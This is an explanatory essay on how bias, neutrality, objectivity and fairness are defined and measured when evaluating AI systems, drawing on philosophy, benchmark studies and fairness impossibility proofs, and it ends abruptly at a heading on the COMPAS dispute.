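# Bias, Fairness and Objectivity as Standards for Judging AI Systems

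## What a claim of bias leaves unsaid

Bias in an artificial intelligence (AI) system is a departure of its outputs from some standard, such as the truth, a group's share of the population, equal treatment or a law. Fairness, neutrality and objectivity each mean meeting some such standard. Developers, regulators, journalists and academic researchers all test AI systems for these properties, and they sometimes get conflicting results for the same system. Poor tests explain part of the conflict. Another part arises before any testing starts, because two people who call a chatbot biased may be comparing it with different standards.

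### Language models, prompts and benchmarks

Most of the systems in these disputes are language models. A language model is a computer program that continues a text one short piece at a time by calculating which piece is likely to come next. In training, the developer's software adjusts billions of numbers inside the model until its predictions fit a huge collection of text. Developers then train it further to give answers that people rate as helpful or that follow the company's own rules. A chatbot such as ChatGPT is a language model that people use through a conversation window.

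A prompt is the text that the model receives, which includes the user's question, any earlier conversation, and often instructions from the company that the user does not see. Small changes in a prompt can change the answer. The same prompt can also produce different answers, because the program usually picks among the likely continuations partly at random. Testers therefore have to infer a model's attitudes by sending it prompts and examining the answers. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, which lets testers compare several models or two versions of one. The grader may be a person or another AI model.

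### Four blanks in a short sentence

Nobody could check the claim "This chatbot is biased" because it omits the standard of comparison, the people whose judgment counts, the prompts, and how the chatbot will be used.

*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) points out that bias in statistics means a gap between an estimated quantity and the truth. A bathroom scale that adds two kilograms is biased, and anyone with a reference weight can show it. Claims of political bias have no equivalent reference. People typically use the term to mean a deviation from neutrality, and the same paper objects that neutrality has no clear definition.

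When a standard leaves room for interpretation, it matters whose judgment is used. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025), a paper on how to evaluate AI systems that generate text and other content, discusses two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Both relied on crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay, who received only a broad definition of a stereotype and had to supply the rest. If one worker counted a factually true generalization about a group as a stereotype and another did not, the final score would mix their two definitions.

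Testers can also choose from many kinds of prompts. To look for political bias, researchers have given models political questionnaires, asked them to rate transcripts of presidential debates, told them to impersonate people of different political stances, and had them write limericks about politicians to analyze the tone. Aldahoul and colleagues put bills, court cases and survey questions to 43 models. They found that the same model may express positions more liberal than those of strong Democrats on one issue and more conservative than those of strong Republicans on another. A tester who asked only about the first issue would report that the model is left-wing, while one who averaged over all the issues might report that it is moderate.

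An output that is a fault in one setting may be harmless or even welcome in another. Wallach and colleagues imagine a tool that measures how much of a system's output demeans particular social groups. If a company blocks everything the tool flags, it may also block help that members of those groups want with writing about their own lives. The same tool might work well enough for comparing two models in a laboratory.

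A complete claim of bias might read: "On 200 requests about immigration policy, this chatbot gave more detailed help to people arguing for tighter limits than to people arguing for looser ones, in the judgment of six readers, three from each side. A homework service for schools should treat both alike." A second tester could repeat the test, and a critic could object to any one part of the claim.

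### Four words that people run together

In everyday speech, bias means a tendency to err in the same direction, often with a suggestion of prejudice. Fairness concerns the treatment of people and groups. Neutrality means favoring no side in a dispute. Objectivity means basing a statement on the facts rather than on the wishes or viewpoint of whoever makes it.

Suppose one political party says human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, its rival denies this, and a user asks a chatbot which party is right. The chatbot replies that human activity is the main cause and summarizes the evidence. That answer is objective in the everyday sense, but it is not neutral if neutrality means giving the two parties' positions equal standing. A reply with one paragraph for each party and no verdict would be neutral in this sense but would give the user a false picture of the evidence. Now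 suppose the chatbot gives the full, accurate reply to people who write standard English and a dismissive two-line reply to people who write in a dialect. It is then unfair to some of its users, even if every reply is accurate. Someone who calls this chatbot "unbiased" could be right or wrong, depending on whether they mean that it is objective, neutral or fair.

### Constructs and operationalizations

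Testers can't observe the fairness of an answer directly, as they can its word count, so they must infer it from things they can observe. Social scientists call such a property a construct, and they call the procedure that turns it into a number its operationalization. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain the difference between a construct and its operationalization using the example of schoolteachers' quality.

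Many American school districts want to know how effective each teacher is. They cannot see effectiveness, but they have test scores on file. EVAAS, a widely used system from the software company SAS, infers a teacher's effectiveness from changes in students' scores. Put simply, its main model treats a student's score in a subject as a sum:

score = district average + Σ (share of teaching time × teacher's effect) + error

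The Σ sums the bracketed product over the student's present and past teachers. The model treats each teacher as average until the scores move the estimate up or down. The formula also includes decisions that are easy to miss, such as having no separate term for a student's home or health and giving a teacher no credit for anything the tests leave out.

The resulting number may not measure good teaching. Jacobs and Wallach retell the case of Tim Clifford, a respected New York teacher with more than 26 years of experience, whom a similar model scored at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. Teaching hardly ever changes that much in a year, so the score must have reflected something else. EVAAS also gave consistently lower scores to teachers at schools with more non-white students, poorer students and students still learning English. Jacobs and Wallach think it far more likely that these scores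 reflect existing inequalities than that more effective teachers avoid those schools. A district that equates the score with teacher quality cannot ask which explanation is correct.

When a company reports that its model scored 94 percent for fairness, the score depends on the prompts, the scoring rule, the judges and the method of averaging. How well that figure measures fairness (its construct validity) is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

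### Concepts, conceptions and endless disputes

People who disagree about fairness usually share a general idea of it, but that idea is too vague to give testers a definition they can measure. Rawls (1971), in *Justice as Fairness*, the opening chapter of *A Theory of Justice*, distinguishes the concept of justice from the various conceptions of it, a distinction he credits to the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Under the concept, institutions are just when they make no arbitrary distinctions between persons and strike a proper balance between competing claims. Nearly everyone can agree to that, because it leaves "arbitrary" and "proper" undefined. A conception defines them with principles that specify which differences between people matter and which division of advantages is right.

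Rawls concedes that the distinction between a concept and its conceptions "settles no important questions", but it does show where a disagreement lies. Two managers can agree that software for screening job applicants must draw no arbitrary distinctions, and still disagree about whether it is arbitrary to distinguish applicants by a five-year gap in employment when most of those with such gaps were raising children. They share the concept but hold different conceptions of it. A tester has to pick one conception, because a scoring rule must specify which distinctions count as arbitrary.

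The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that, for some words, further argument could not bring everyone to one conception. His *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956) begins with two disputes about a picture. If one person says that the paint is oil and another says tempera, both know what they are disagreeing about and can examine the paint. If they disagree about whether the picture is a work of art, they may accept all the same facts and still disagree, because they have different views of what deserves to be called one. An essentially contested concept is one that its users will always dispute in this second way, each side with what Gallie calls "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence".

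His model case is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles. It has no points, no official judges and no season. One team specializes in speed, another in direction, others in swerve or spin, and the champions are whichever team plays the game best. Each team's supporters give their own side the title. They are all watching the same game, and every bowler needs a little of each quality, but no rule fixes how much speed should weigh against direction. Gallie draws seven conditions from the example:

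- The word praises. To apply it is to credit someone with a valued achievement.
- The achievement has several parts, although people value it as a whole.
- People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders of importance.
- The achievement can change with circumstances in ways that nobody can lay down in advance.
- Each side knows that others contest its use of the word, and understands something of their criteria.
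- All sides trace the concept back to an exemplar, an original model or tradition whose authority they accept.
- It is plausible that the competition between them keeps the original achievement alive or improves it.

The last two conditions separate a contested concept from a muddle, in which people use one word for two things and don't really disagree. Gallie counted art, democracy and social justice as contested. He found two rival descriptions of social justice, one in which people of merit receive their due and another in which all who cooperate receive the means of a worthwhile life. Jacobs and Wallach also count fairness as contested.

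Neutrality appears to meet most of the conditions. It is usually a term of praise, and it has parts (accuracy, tone, the amount of help, willingness to answer at all) that people rank differently. It is less clear that people share an exemplar. Some people who want a neutral chatbot have a judge in mind, others an encyclopedia or a civil servant. A judge's job is to reach a verdict, while a civil servant's is often to withhold one. Bias fits the conditions less well, because it names a fault and the word covers both statistical error and prejudice. A statistician and a civil rights lawyer who argue over whether a model is biased may simply be using the word in different senses, in which case the argument ends as soon as they notice. Checking for this confusion first can prevent a resolvable dispute from being mistaken for an endless one.

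### When "contested" becomes an excuse

Calling neutrality a contested concept can help people avoid a test. A developer can cite philosophers' disagreement as a reason not to define neutrality, and a critic can cite it as a reason to dismiss any favorable result.

Aldahoul and colleagues argue that political bias cannot be well defined because political neutrality is not, so they drop the term. They instead measure ideology, meaning a pattern of expressed positions, and place the models on the same scales as members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and American voters. This lets other researchers check a model's place on such a scale without first agreeing on where neutral lies. But a school board that learns that a chatbot's answers resemble a moderate senator's votes still does not know whether the chatbot favors a side when students ask about abortion. To find out, someone has to define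 what counts as favoring a side.

Some traditions in measurement theory require users to agree on what a construct means before they accept any measure of it. Jacobs and Wallach consider this impractical because people often need to measure the very things they disagree about. They ask only that testers state which meaning they are measuring. Critics can then challenge the definition, which is an argument about values, or show that the procedure does not match it, which is an argument about measurement. Without a stated definition, these arguments are hard to tell apart, and the people most affected by a system have little chance of taking part because the values are built into the mathematics.

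Wallach and colleagues give the example of measuring text that demeans social groups, a phrase that could cover almost anything. They first choose the groups, such as women, people over 40 and people with disabilities. They then adopt a general definition that covers dehumanizing or offensive associations and threats to people's security or dignity. This is still too vague to count, so they narrow it to patterns of language that researchers have described, such as equating a group with an animal, an object or a disease. They then count how often these patterns occur in an output. Because the list of patterns is explicit, a colleague can object that it omits common slurs, people with disabilities can object that it omits the habit of calling them "inspirational", and the testers can revise it. If the testers had told their annotators to mark whatever seemed demeaning, the same omissions could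 have gone unnoticed.

Gallie also thought that people could reason about contested concepts. He held that an argument can have force even for people it fails to convert, and that it can justify a wavering person in changing sides. He hoped that people who recognized a concept as contested would come to value rival uses of it as continuing criticism of their own. But he admitted that some people who lose hope of persuading their opponents might turn on them instead.

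### Right and wrong answers under a chosen standard

A verdict of bias depends on a standard that somebody chose, but once the standard is chosen, the verdict can be right or wrong. The simplest example in Jacobs and Wallach is height. Whoever measures a person's height has to decide whether to count shoes and hair, and for someone who uses a wheelchair, sitting height may matter more than standing height. But once the tester has decided on standing height without shoes, it is wrong to record a person who is 170 centimeters tall as 180.

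The measurement can also be wrong in ways that anyone can demonstrate. Each reading is the true height plus some error, and the mean of many readings approaches the true height only if the errors average out to zero. On dating websites, both men and women overstate their height, but men do so more often and by more, so an average of these reports would exaggerate the difference between the sexes however many profiles it included. Statisticians call this kind of error bias, and it exists whether or not people accept the definition of height.

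A chatbot can likewise be judged against a standard, such as giving equally detailed help to matching requests from two parties. If it writes 600 words for one party and 150 for the other on topic after topic, it fails that standard, and even someone who thinks the standard is foolish has to agree. That person can still argue that the standard is wrong for the purpose, just as standing height is the wrong measure for setting the kitchen counter of someone who uses a wheelchair. That argument also depends on reasons, such as whether the person can reach the counter.

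## Stating what an output is biased against, and for which use

People call coins, referees, newspapers and computer programs biased. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, in *Bias* (2022), argues that biased things of all these kinds depart systematically from a norm or standard of correctness. The history of the word fits this account. In the English game of lawn bowling, players roll a ball toward a smaller one, and makers used to weight one side of the ball, usually with lead, so that it would curve. That pull to one side was the ball's bias, according to an extract from Kelly's book in Princeton Alumni Weekly. The curve is a departure only relative to the straight path of an evenly weighted ball.

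### Systematic departure from a norm

Bias differs from ordinary error in being systematic. Public Discourse (2023), in a review of the book, gives the example of a criminal court, whose standard is to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Faulty evidence will sometimes lead the court to a wrong verdict, but if those mistakes follow no pattern, the court is unbiased. A judge who assumes that defendants of one race are probably guilty is biased, because the resulting mistakes will follow a pattern. Similarly, one thin reply about a political party is weak evidence that a chatbot is biased. A tester needs enough replies to see whether the thin ones are consistently about the same party.

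Kelly also requires the norm to be genuine, not just a convention or a statistical average. Kishore's review of *Bias* (2024) illustrates this with a ride-hailing driver who finds a pretext to cancel every booking from a Black woman. Hardly anyone disputes the norm this driver breaks, but many of the norms people apply to chatbots are contested.

Some systematic departures don't look like bias. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, mentions a speaker who always pronounces the name of the logician Gödel as "girdle". Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, in its review of Kelly's *Bias*, describes a basketball referee who misunderstands one rule and misapplies it to both teams equally often. The referee is incompetent but favors neither team. Kelly answers that he is sharpening a loose everyday concept and may depart from ordinary usage in borderline cases. He also observes that typical biases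 involve a failure to treat like cases alike, which is the more useful idea for testing. A chatbot that gives every historical date one year late needs fixing, but few people would call it biased. Calling it biased would make sense if it dated one country's inventions correctly and a rival country's ten years late.

Johnson defends a rival account, in which a bias is whatever leads a person or program to one conclusion when the evidence allows several. Human vision, for example, assumes that light comes from above, which lets people see bumps and hollows in a flat, shaded drawing. A bias in this sense may be good or bad, and every learner needs one. Kelly replied in *In Defense of Bias* that many typical cases of bias are not best understood this way.

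A tester can use both accounts. Someone who asks a language model for a story about a nurse usually doesn't mention the nurse's sex, so the model has to fill it in, and over many stories it will show some tendency. Johnson's account explains why there must be a tendency, but the tester needs a norm to call that tendency a fault.

The norm can also change with the job. In one of Kelly's examples, a woman is convinced before a trial that the defendant is guilty. She is biased if she is the judge, but not if she is a witness who saw the crime. Kishore objects that a judge might set such a conviction aside and decide on the evidence alone, so the role by itself doesn't prove bias. But the role still determines what counts as doing the job well. A student who asks a debate-practice program for the case against a wealth tax should get one side of the argument, but the same text would be a poor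 answer from a program that summarizes the news.

### Why people see bias in those who disagree with them

Kelly's account also explains why people accused of bias so often accuse their accusers of the same thing. When two people hold opposite political views, each thinks the other is mistaken, and since the other's mistakes keep going in the same direction, each has grounds to call them systematic. Kelly thinks this is true even if the two are equally informed and rational. To avoid concluding that the other is biased, one of them would have to give up the view in dispute.

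Pronin (2007), in *Perception and misperception of bias in human judgment*, reports a similar asymmetry in psychology, where people recognize and even overestimate bias in human judgment, except when the bias is their own. One reason is that they look inward for signs of bias, although bias mostly operates outside awareness. Another is that they take their own perceptions to reflect reality directly, so they conclude that anyone who sees things differently is biased. Kelly adds that people examine themselves by their own norms and naturally find that they meet them. The reviewer for Public Discourse, who opposes abortion, recalls a colleague who wondered how someone with that view could teach the subject fairly. When asked whether a teacher on the other side would face the same problem, the colleague replied that that was different.

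A reader who finds a chatbot slanted is therefore describing both the chatbot and the distance between its answers and the reader's own views. Such charges may still differ in merit, because one party to a dispute may be following the evidence while the other departs from it. Kelly thinks the unbiased party is then in a stronger position to stand firm. A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews questions this with the example of a man who has a reliable inner compass but no evidence that he has one. He points north correctly every time, but he has no more reason to trust himself than someone who is guessing. If that is right, being unbiased doesn't give a person a way to settle the dispute with an opponent.

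### Statistical, moral and legal standards

Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, sort biases by the kind of standard an output departs from. A statistical bias is a departure from a figure such as the true share of a population, a moral bias is a departure from a moral norm, and a legal bias is a departure from a law. In the American figures they cite, women are 7.8 percent of aerospace engineers and 97 percent of speech and language pathologists. Both professions differ greatly from the general population, but whether either difference is unjust depends on other facts, such as whether employers have kept people out. Danks and London suggest that the engineering figure may be the better evidence of discrimination, because women have a history of facing discrimination at work, but they don't rule out that something unjust also keeps men out of speech pathology.

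These standards can conflict. Suppose a law forbids lenders to consider a customer's sex, but sex helps predict repayment. A lending program that uses this information violates the legal standard, while one that ignores it departs from the statistical standard. Danks and London point out that no program can be unbiased by every standard in such a case, so the developers have to decide which departure is worse. Developers may sometimes even want their program to depart from a standard. For example, if the program will help allocate health care, they might deliberately train it on data that differ from current practice so that it doesn't preserve an unjust pattern.

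Whether a system is biased also depends on its intended use. Danks and London imagine a self-driving car trained only on the streets of Pittsburgh. It may have no statistical bias relative to how people drive in Pittsburgh, but it is biased relative to how they drive across the United States, because it has picked up local habits. The same car, with its code unchanged, would be dangerous in Britain, where traffic keeps to the left.

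Official and scholarly definitions rarely settle which standard to use. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum call a system biased only if it discriminates systematically and unfairly. They trace bias to three sources: existing social prejudices, technical limits and design choices, and use in a setting the designers did not foresee. These categories help an investigator find where a bias came from, but the investigator still has to decide what is unfair.

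ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 technical report from two international standards bodies, defines bias without reference to unfairness, as a systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people or groups in comparison to others. Bias in this sense is easier to count than unfairness, but it includes a film service offering children and adults different films, so anyone using the definition must decide which differences matter. NIST Special Publication 1270 (2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, groups biases as systemic (arising from institutions), statistical and computational, or human. A company can use these categories as a checklist of places to look for bias, but the publication doesn't specify what proportion of its story generator's characters should be women.

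### One hundred stories about a profession

In a hypothetical profession, 85 percent of members are women. A tester asks a language model for 100 short stories, each about a member of this profession, without mentioning the character's sex. The main character is a woman in 70 stories and a man in 30. The tester scores this set of stories against three standards.

| Standard | Women expected | Departure | Verdict |
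|---|---|---|---|
| Actual share of the profession | 85 | 15 too few | Biased toward men |
| Even split | 50 | 20 too many | Biased toward women |
| Share chosen for a recruitment campaign | 70 | None | Unbiased |

Chance is unlikely to explain either departure. If the model picked each character independently with an 85 percent chance of a woman, about 95 percent of such sets would contain between 78 and 92 women. With a 50 percent chance, the range would be about 40 to 60. Seventy is outside both ranges. Even if the testers ran the model again and got almost the same number, they could still disagree.

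Each standard suits some use. An editor illustrating an article on who does this work has reason to match the actual share, since readers may take the pictures as information. A publisher of language exercises might prefer an even split, so that learners practice "he" and "she" equally and don't come to associate the job with one sex. A professional body that wants to attract more men might choose 30 percent men. It would have to justify that figure separately, because statistics about the profession cannot show what its membership ought to be.

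The actual share depends on the country, the year, and whether the tester counts everyone in the profession or only those now entering it, so the tester has to specify all three. A standard such as 85 percent women also applies only to a set of stories, so a user who asks for one story and gets one about a woman has learned almost nothing about the model's bias.

If all 100 stories were about women, the set would have too many women by all three standards, with 15 too many by the first, 50 by the second and 30 by the third. A model could easily produce such a set by choosing the likelier sex each time. Each choice would be a reasonable guess, but the set as a whole would leave out the men who do the job.

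### The Gemini pictures of 2024

In February 2024 Google withdrew its Gemini chatbot's feature for generating pictures of people. Users who asked for German soldiers of 1943 had received pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era uniforms. Google explained that it had tuned the feature to show a range of people and had failed to allow for requests where a range was clearly wrong.

The standard behind that tuning is sensible for some requests. Someone who asks for a picture of a person walking a dog has not specified an ethnicity, and if every picture showed a white person, many users would reasonably feel left out. But a request for German soldiers of 1943 refers to a particular army, and most people who make it want to know what that army looked like, so the right standard is the historical record. If the user had asked for the cast of a play with modern, mixed casting, the same pictures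 could have been a good answer.

*Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives two more examples of the same fault. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, answered that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. Gemini recommended the English actor Benedict Cumberbatch for the role of the last emperor of China. The paper attributes these errors to treating every distinction between groups as a prejudice.

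### What researchers left unstated

Researchers who measure bias have often been unclear about their own standard. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed all the papers they knew of up to May 2020 on bias in language technology for written text, 146 in total. For each paper, they recorded the stated reasons for considering bias a problem and what was measured.

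About 16 percent of the papers gave only a vague reason for studying bias, or none, and 32 percent raised no apparent ethical concern, often treating bias as a matter of performance. Thirty papers were motivated by the unfair distribution of things like jobs or credit, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce that harm. Many of the others measured stereotypes inside a model and assumed that these would eventually affect tasks such as sorting job applications.

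The surveyed papers also used one phrase for different faults. Some found "racial bias" where a model placed names common among African Americans closer to unpleasant words. Others found it where an abusive-language detector rated tweets with features of African-American English as more offensive. The first fault is in how a model represents people and the second is in how a program treats the people who write the tweets, so a remedy for one may not fix the other. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behavior is harmful, in what way, to whom and why.

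Later evidence suggests that many tests still omit this. Wang and colleagues reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models, found by July 2024. More than half measured associations, such as which jobs a model gives to men and women when it completes a sentence, and did not specify whether the answers should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. This review counted benchmarks and the 2020 survey counted papers, so comparing them can't show a rate of improvement.

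### When treating groups differently is correct

The same review found that 32 of the 37 benchmarks reward a model for treating all groups alike. This standard is easy to apply, since a tester only has to change "man" to "woman" in a prompt and check whether the answer changes. But it gives the wrong result when the right answer depends on the group.

Wang and colleagues built eight benchmarks of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. In half of the questions, the correct answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them the same. One question is about what an American clothing store that bans headwear at work may forbid an interviewee to wear. The correct answer is a baseball cap, not a hijab, because US law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religious practice.

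Four of the benchmarks are descriptive, meaning their answers depend on facts or laws, and the other four are normative, meaning their answers depend on values. For example, one normative benchmark includes a question about who should avoid wearing a war bonnet to a costume party, and the answer scored as correct is a white American rather than a member of the Lakota tribe.

The researchers calculate two scores. Difference awareness is the share of the first half of the questions on which the model picks the correct group. Contextual awareness penalizes a model for drawing distinctions where it shouldn't:

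contextual awareness = correct distinctions ÷ (correct distinctions + distinctions drawn where none was due)

The first term counts correct answers in the first half of the questions, and the last term counts mistakes in the second half. Random guessing would give about one third on each score. A model that answered every question in the first half correctly but also drew a distinction in every question in the second half would score 1 for difference awareness and only 0.5 for contextual awareness. A tester who looked only at the first score would miss that the model distinguishes between groups even when it should not.

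The team tested ten models in late 2024. Two of them, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b, had looked the fairest on two popular older benchmarks, with scores between 0.95 and 1, but they seldom scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness.

The team also prompted three of the larger models to be unbiased, using four wordings from earlier research. Difference awareness fell in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation then answered that neither sex was. Prompts that encouraged distinctions raised difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, so general instructions in either direction seem to be a poor substitute for knowing the particular case.

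Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the normative half of the test relies on value judgments that people dispute. In one benchmark, the question is whether there should be more effort to increase the number of Black Americans or white Americans in a given occupation, and where Black Americans are underrepresented, "Black Americans" is scored as correct. A person who opposes affirmative action would choose "no additional effort" and fail. A low score here may therefore reflect only a political difference from the testers, whereas a low score on the clothing-store questions means that a model has the law wrong. The researchers let users pick the benchmarks that match their purposes, and they generally advise against averaging the eight scores.

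### Whether a standard test predicts behavior in use

Even if a tester accepts a benchmark's standard, the benchmark may not predict bias in the intended use. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) compared short, artificial tests of gender and occupation with three tasks closer to what people ask for. In one artificial test, the model had to complete a fragment such as "accountant is", and the researchers compared the probabilities of male and female words. In another, it had to identify whom "he" or "she" referred to in a sentence about, for instance, a physician and a secretary.

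The realistic tasks were a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have a certain job, a description of an imaginary customer for a product designer, and a short reading exercise for someone learning English. The team used 40 occupations, half with a majority of women and half with a majority of men. It collected 30 or 64 texts for each occupation and task, depending on the model, and classified each text by its pronouns. The results went into three formulas, each averaged over the occupations:

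- neutrality = size of the gap between the male share and the female share
- skew = male share − female share
- stereotype = share that fits the occupation's majority sex − share that doesn't

Zero is the ideal for all three, but the formulas can give conflicting results for the same model. If every nurse in its stories were a woman, every mechanic a man, and the other occupations followed the same stereotypes, its skew would be 0 because the two halves would cancel out, but its neutrality and stereotype scores would both be 1, the worst possible.

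The formulas also depend on a choice of standard. The 70 women and 30 men in the example above would give a neutrality score of 0.4. A set that matched the profession, with 85 women and 15 men, would score 0.7 and so count as more biased. Someone who wants stories to reflect the workforce would need a different formula.

Lum and colleagues tested seven models from two families, including three sizes of Meta's Llama-2. The middle size was the least biased of the three on the artificial tests by all three formulas, so a company that trusted those tests would have chosen it. But when the three formulas were applied to three realistic tasks, it was the least biased in only two of the nine comparisons. A size picked at random would have been the least biased in three on average. Results on the realistic tasks didn't match one another closely either, so a model that did well on bedtime stories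 could still have done badly on the reading exercises.

The study covers one kind of bias in long-superseded models, and the researchers wrote the realistic prompts themselves instead of collecting them from users, so it can't establish that artificial tests never predict behavior in use. In the 2025 version, Lum and colleagues conclude more cautiously that there may not yet be evidence to justify standard benchmarks as reliable stand-ins for real-world bias. The burden of proof is therefore on anyone who wants to use a benchmark this way. A school that plans to generate reading exercises would learn more from testing a few hundred of them than from a standard benchmark.

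### Whether accuracy is the one neutral standard

Some people would make accuracy the only standard. They argue that a chatbot should state the facts and leave values to its users. This is appealing because facts don't depend on anyone's politics and people can often check them. Accuracy would have prevented the wrong answers about military fitness requirements and the sex ratio of an occupation.

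However, accuracy doesn't determine which facts to include. Suppose a city had 100 murders in 2019, 150 in 2021 and 120 last year. Murders have fallen by 20 percent since 2021 and risen by 20 percent since 2019. A chatbot that always gave the first figure when asked about the mayor's record, and the second when asked about a rival who held office earlier, could mislead users without saying anything false. Kelly also counts this misleading selection of true facts as bias.

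Giving all three figures would be better, but somebody could still ask why the answer starts in 2019 or leaves out burglaries. The user's purpose partly determines which facts to include. Someone who wants to know whether a policing program that began in 2021 has worked needs figures from before and after that year, both for the city and for similar cities without such a program. Someone deciding where to live may care more about one neighborhood than about any trend. No answer can include every true fact, so the standard has to specify what the facts will be used for.

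Bias differs from inaccuracy in other ways too. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that people who once believed that the sun goes around the earth were following the evidence they had. They were wrong, but it would be odd to call them biased. The lending program that uses a customer's sex may predict repayment very accurately and still be illegal. When a user asks for a story about an imaginary nurse, there is no fact about the nurse's sex for the model to get right.

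Despite these gaps, many outputs fail by any standard a reasonable person would defend for the request. A summary of the city's record that wrongly reports 90 murders last year is no use to the mayor's supporters, the mayor's critics or someone choosing a neighborhood, so a tester can fail it before anyone has agreed on which years to compare.

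## Choosing a definition of fairness when definitions conflict

Two testers can agree that a program should treat two groups equally but disagree about what should be equal. Suppose a court uses a program to predict which defendants will commit another crime. One tester wants the program to label the same share of each group "high risk". The other looks only at people who would not have committed another crime, and wants the same share of them labeled "high risk" in each group. Each definition can be written as an exact formula, and researchers have proved that, except in unusual circumstances, no program can satisfy several of the most popular formulas at once.

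### Formulas that compare groups

The definitions below mostly follow Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, a study of programs that predict reoffending. A tester waits to see who reoffends and then sorts the defendants into four counts:

- true positives (TP): high-risk label, reoffended
- false positives (FP): high-risk label, did not reoffend
- false negatives (FN): low-risk label, reoffended
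- true negatives (TN): low-risk label, did not reoffend

The group's base rate, written p, is the share of its members who reoffended. The same counts can be used for other yes-or-no predictions, such as whether a borrower will default.

| Definition | What must be equal across groups | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | (TP + FP) ÷ everyone | Share of the group with a high-risk label |
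| Equal false positive rates (FPR) | FP ÷ (FP + TN) | Of those who did not reoffend, the share with a high-risk label |
| Equal false negative rates (FNR) | FN ÷ (FN + TP) | Of those who reoffended, the share with a low-risk label |
| Equal predictive value (PPV) | TP ÷ (TP + FP) | Of those with a high-risk label, the share who reoffended |

Testers can easily use the wrong denominator when calculating the false positive rate. The rate is a share of the people who did not reoffend, but *Algorithmic Fairness*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines it as a share of the people with a positive prediction. That share equals 1 − PPV, so a tester who used the entry's definition would be checking predictive value by mistake.

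Some programs give a score between 0 and 1 instead of a label. Calibration within groups requires that, for every score s and every group g:

probability of reoffending, given score s and group g = s

If risk scores are calibrated, 70 percent of the people who score 0.7 should reoffend, whichever group they belong to. Calibrated scores don't guarantee equal predictive value once a court sets a cut-off. If everyone above a cut-off of 0.5 scores 0.6 in one group and 0.9 in another, the high-risk label will be right 60 percent of the time in the first group and 90 percent in the second.

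### Formulas that compare individuals

A program can meet a group definition and still treat two very similar people differently, because the group figures are averages. Individual fairness, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed, rules this out. For any two people x and y:

difference between their outputs ≤ L × distance between x and y

The constant L limits how much the output may change relative to the distance between two inputs. Two loan applicants with nearly identical finances should get nearly identical scores. The difficulty is deciding how to measure distance, for example whether a five-year gap in employment makes two applicants different.

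Counterfactual fairness compares a person with an imagined version of the same person:

output for the person as they are = output if they had belonged to another group

It is hard to test whether a decision would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group. Changing "she" to "he" in an application is not enough, because a woman who had been born male might also have studied a different subject and worked in a different job. The tester therefore needs a model of what group membership causes. Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (LLM stands for large language model) that these causal relationships are often difficult to work out even for a single task.

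### Why the group formulas conflict

Chouldechova's central result is an equation that links the base rate to three of the rates in the table. It follows from the definitions. Take a group of N people:

1. pN of them reoffend, and the program catches all but the false negatives, so TP = pN × (1 − FNR).
2. (1 − p)N of them do not reoffend, so FP = (1 − p)N × FPR.
3. Because PPV = TP ÷ (TP + FP), it is also true that FP ÷ TP = (1 − PPV) ÷ PPV.

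Putting the first two lines into the third and solving for the false positive rate gives:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value and the same false negative rate, their false positive rates can differ only through p/(1 − p), where p is a group's base rate. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false positive rate, unless the program makes no false positives.

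Here is the arithmetic for two groups of 1,000 people, with a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 20% |
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| True positives | 400 | 160 |
| False negatives | 100 | 40 |
| False positives | 100 | 40 |
| True negatives | 400 | 760 |
| False positive rate | 100 ÷ 500 = 20% | 40 ÷ 800 = 5% |

A high-risk label is equally reliable in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. But people who would not have reoffended are four times as likely to get the label in Group A as in Group B.

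The court could remove this difference only by creating another. To lower Group A's false positive rate to 5 percent while keeping the PPV at 0.8, the program would have to flag only 100 of the group's 500 reoffenders. If it instead still flagged 400 of them, with only 25 false positives, the label would be right 94 percent of the time in Group A and 80 percent in Group B. Chouldechova suggests that letting predictive value differ may be best in at least some cases. One way to do this is to set a different cut-off for each group, which many people would also call unfair.

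*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a similar result for scores. It considered three conditions: scores are calibrated within each group, reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and so do people who don't reoffend. A method can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the method predicts perfectly.

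The reason is fairly simple. In a calibrated group, the scores add up to the number of people who reoffend, so the average score equals p. If reoffenders average a and the others average b, then:

p × a + (1 − p) × b = p, and so b = p/(1 − p) × (1 − a)

If a and b are the same in two groups but p differs, the equation can hold for both groups only if a = 1 and b = 0, which means perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the situation is close to one of the two exceptions. Their result applies to human judges as much as to software, because the proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced.

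### The COMPAS dispute

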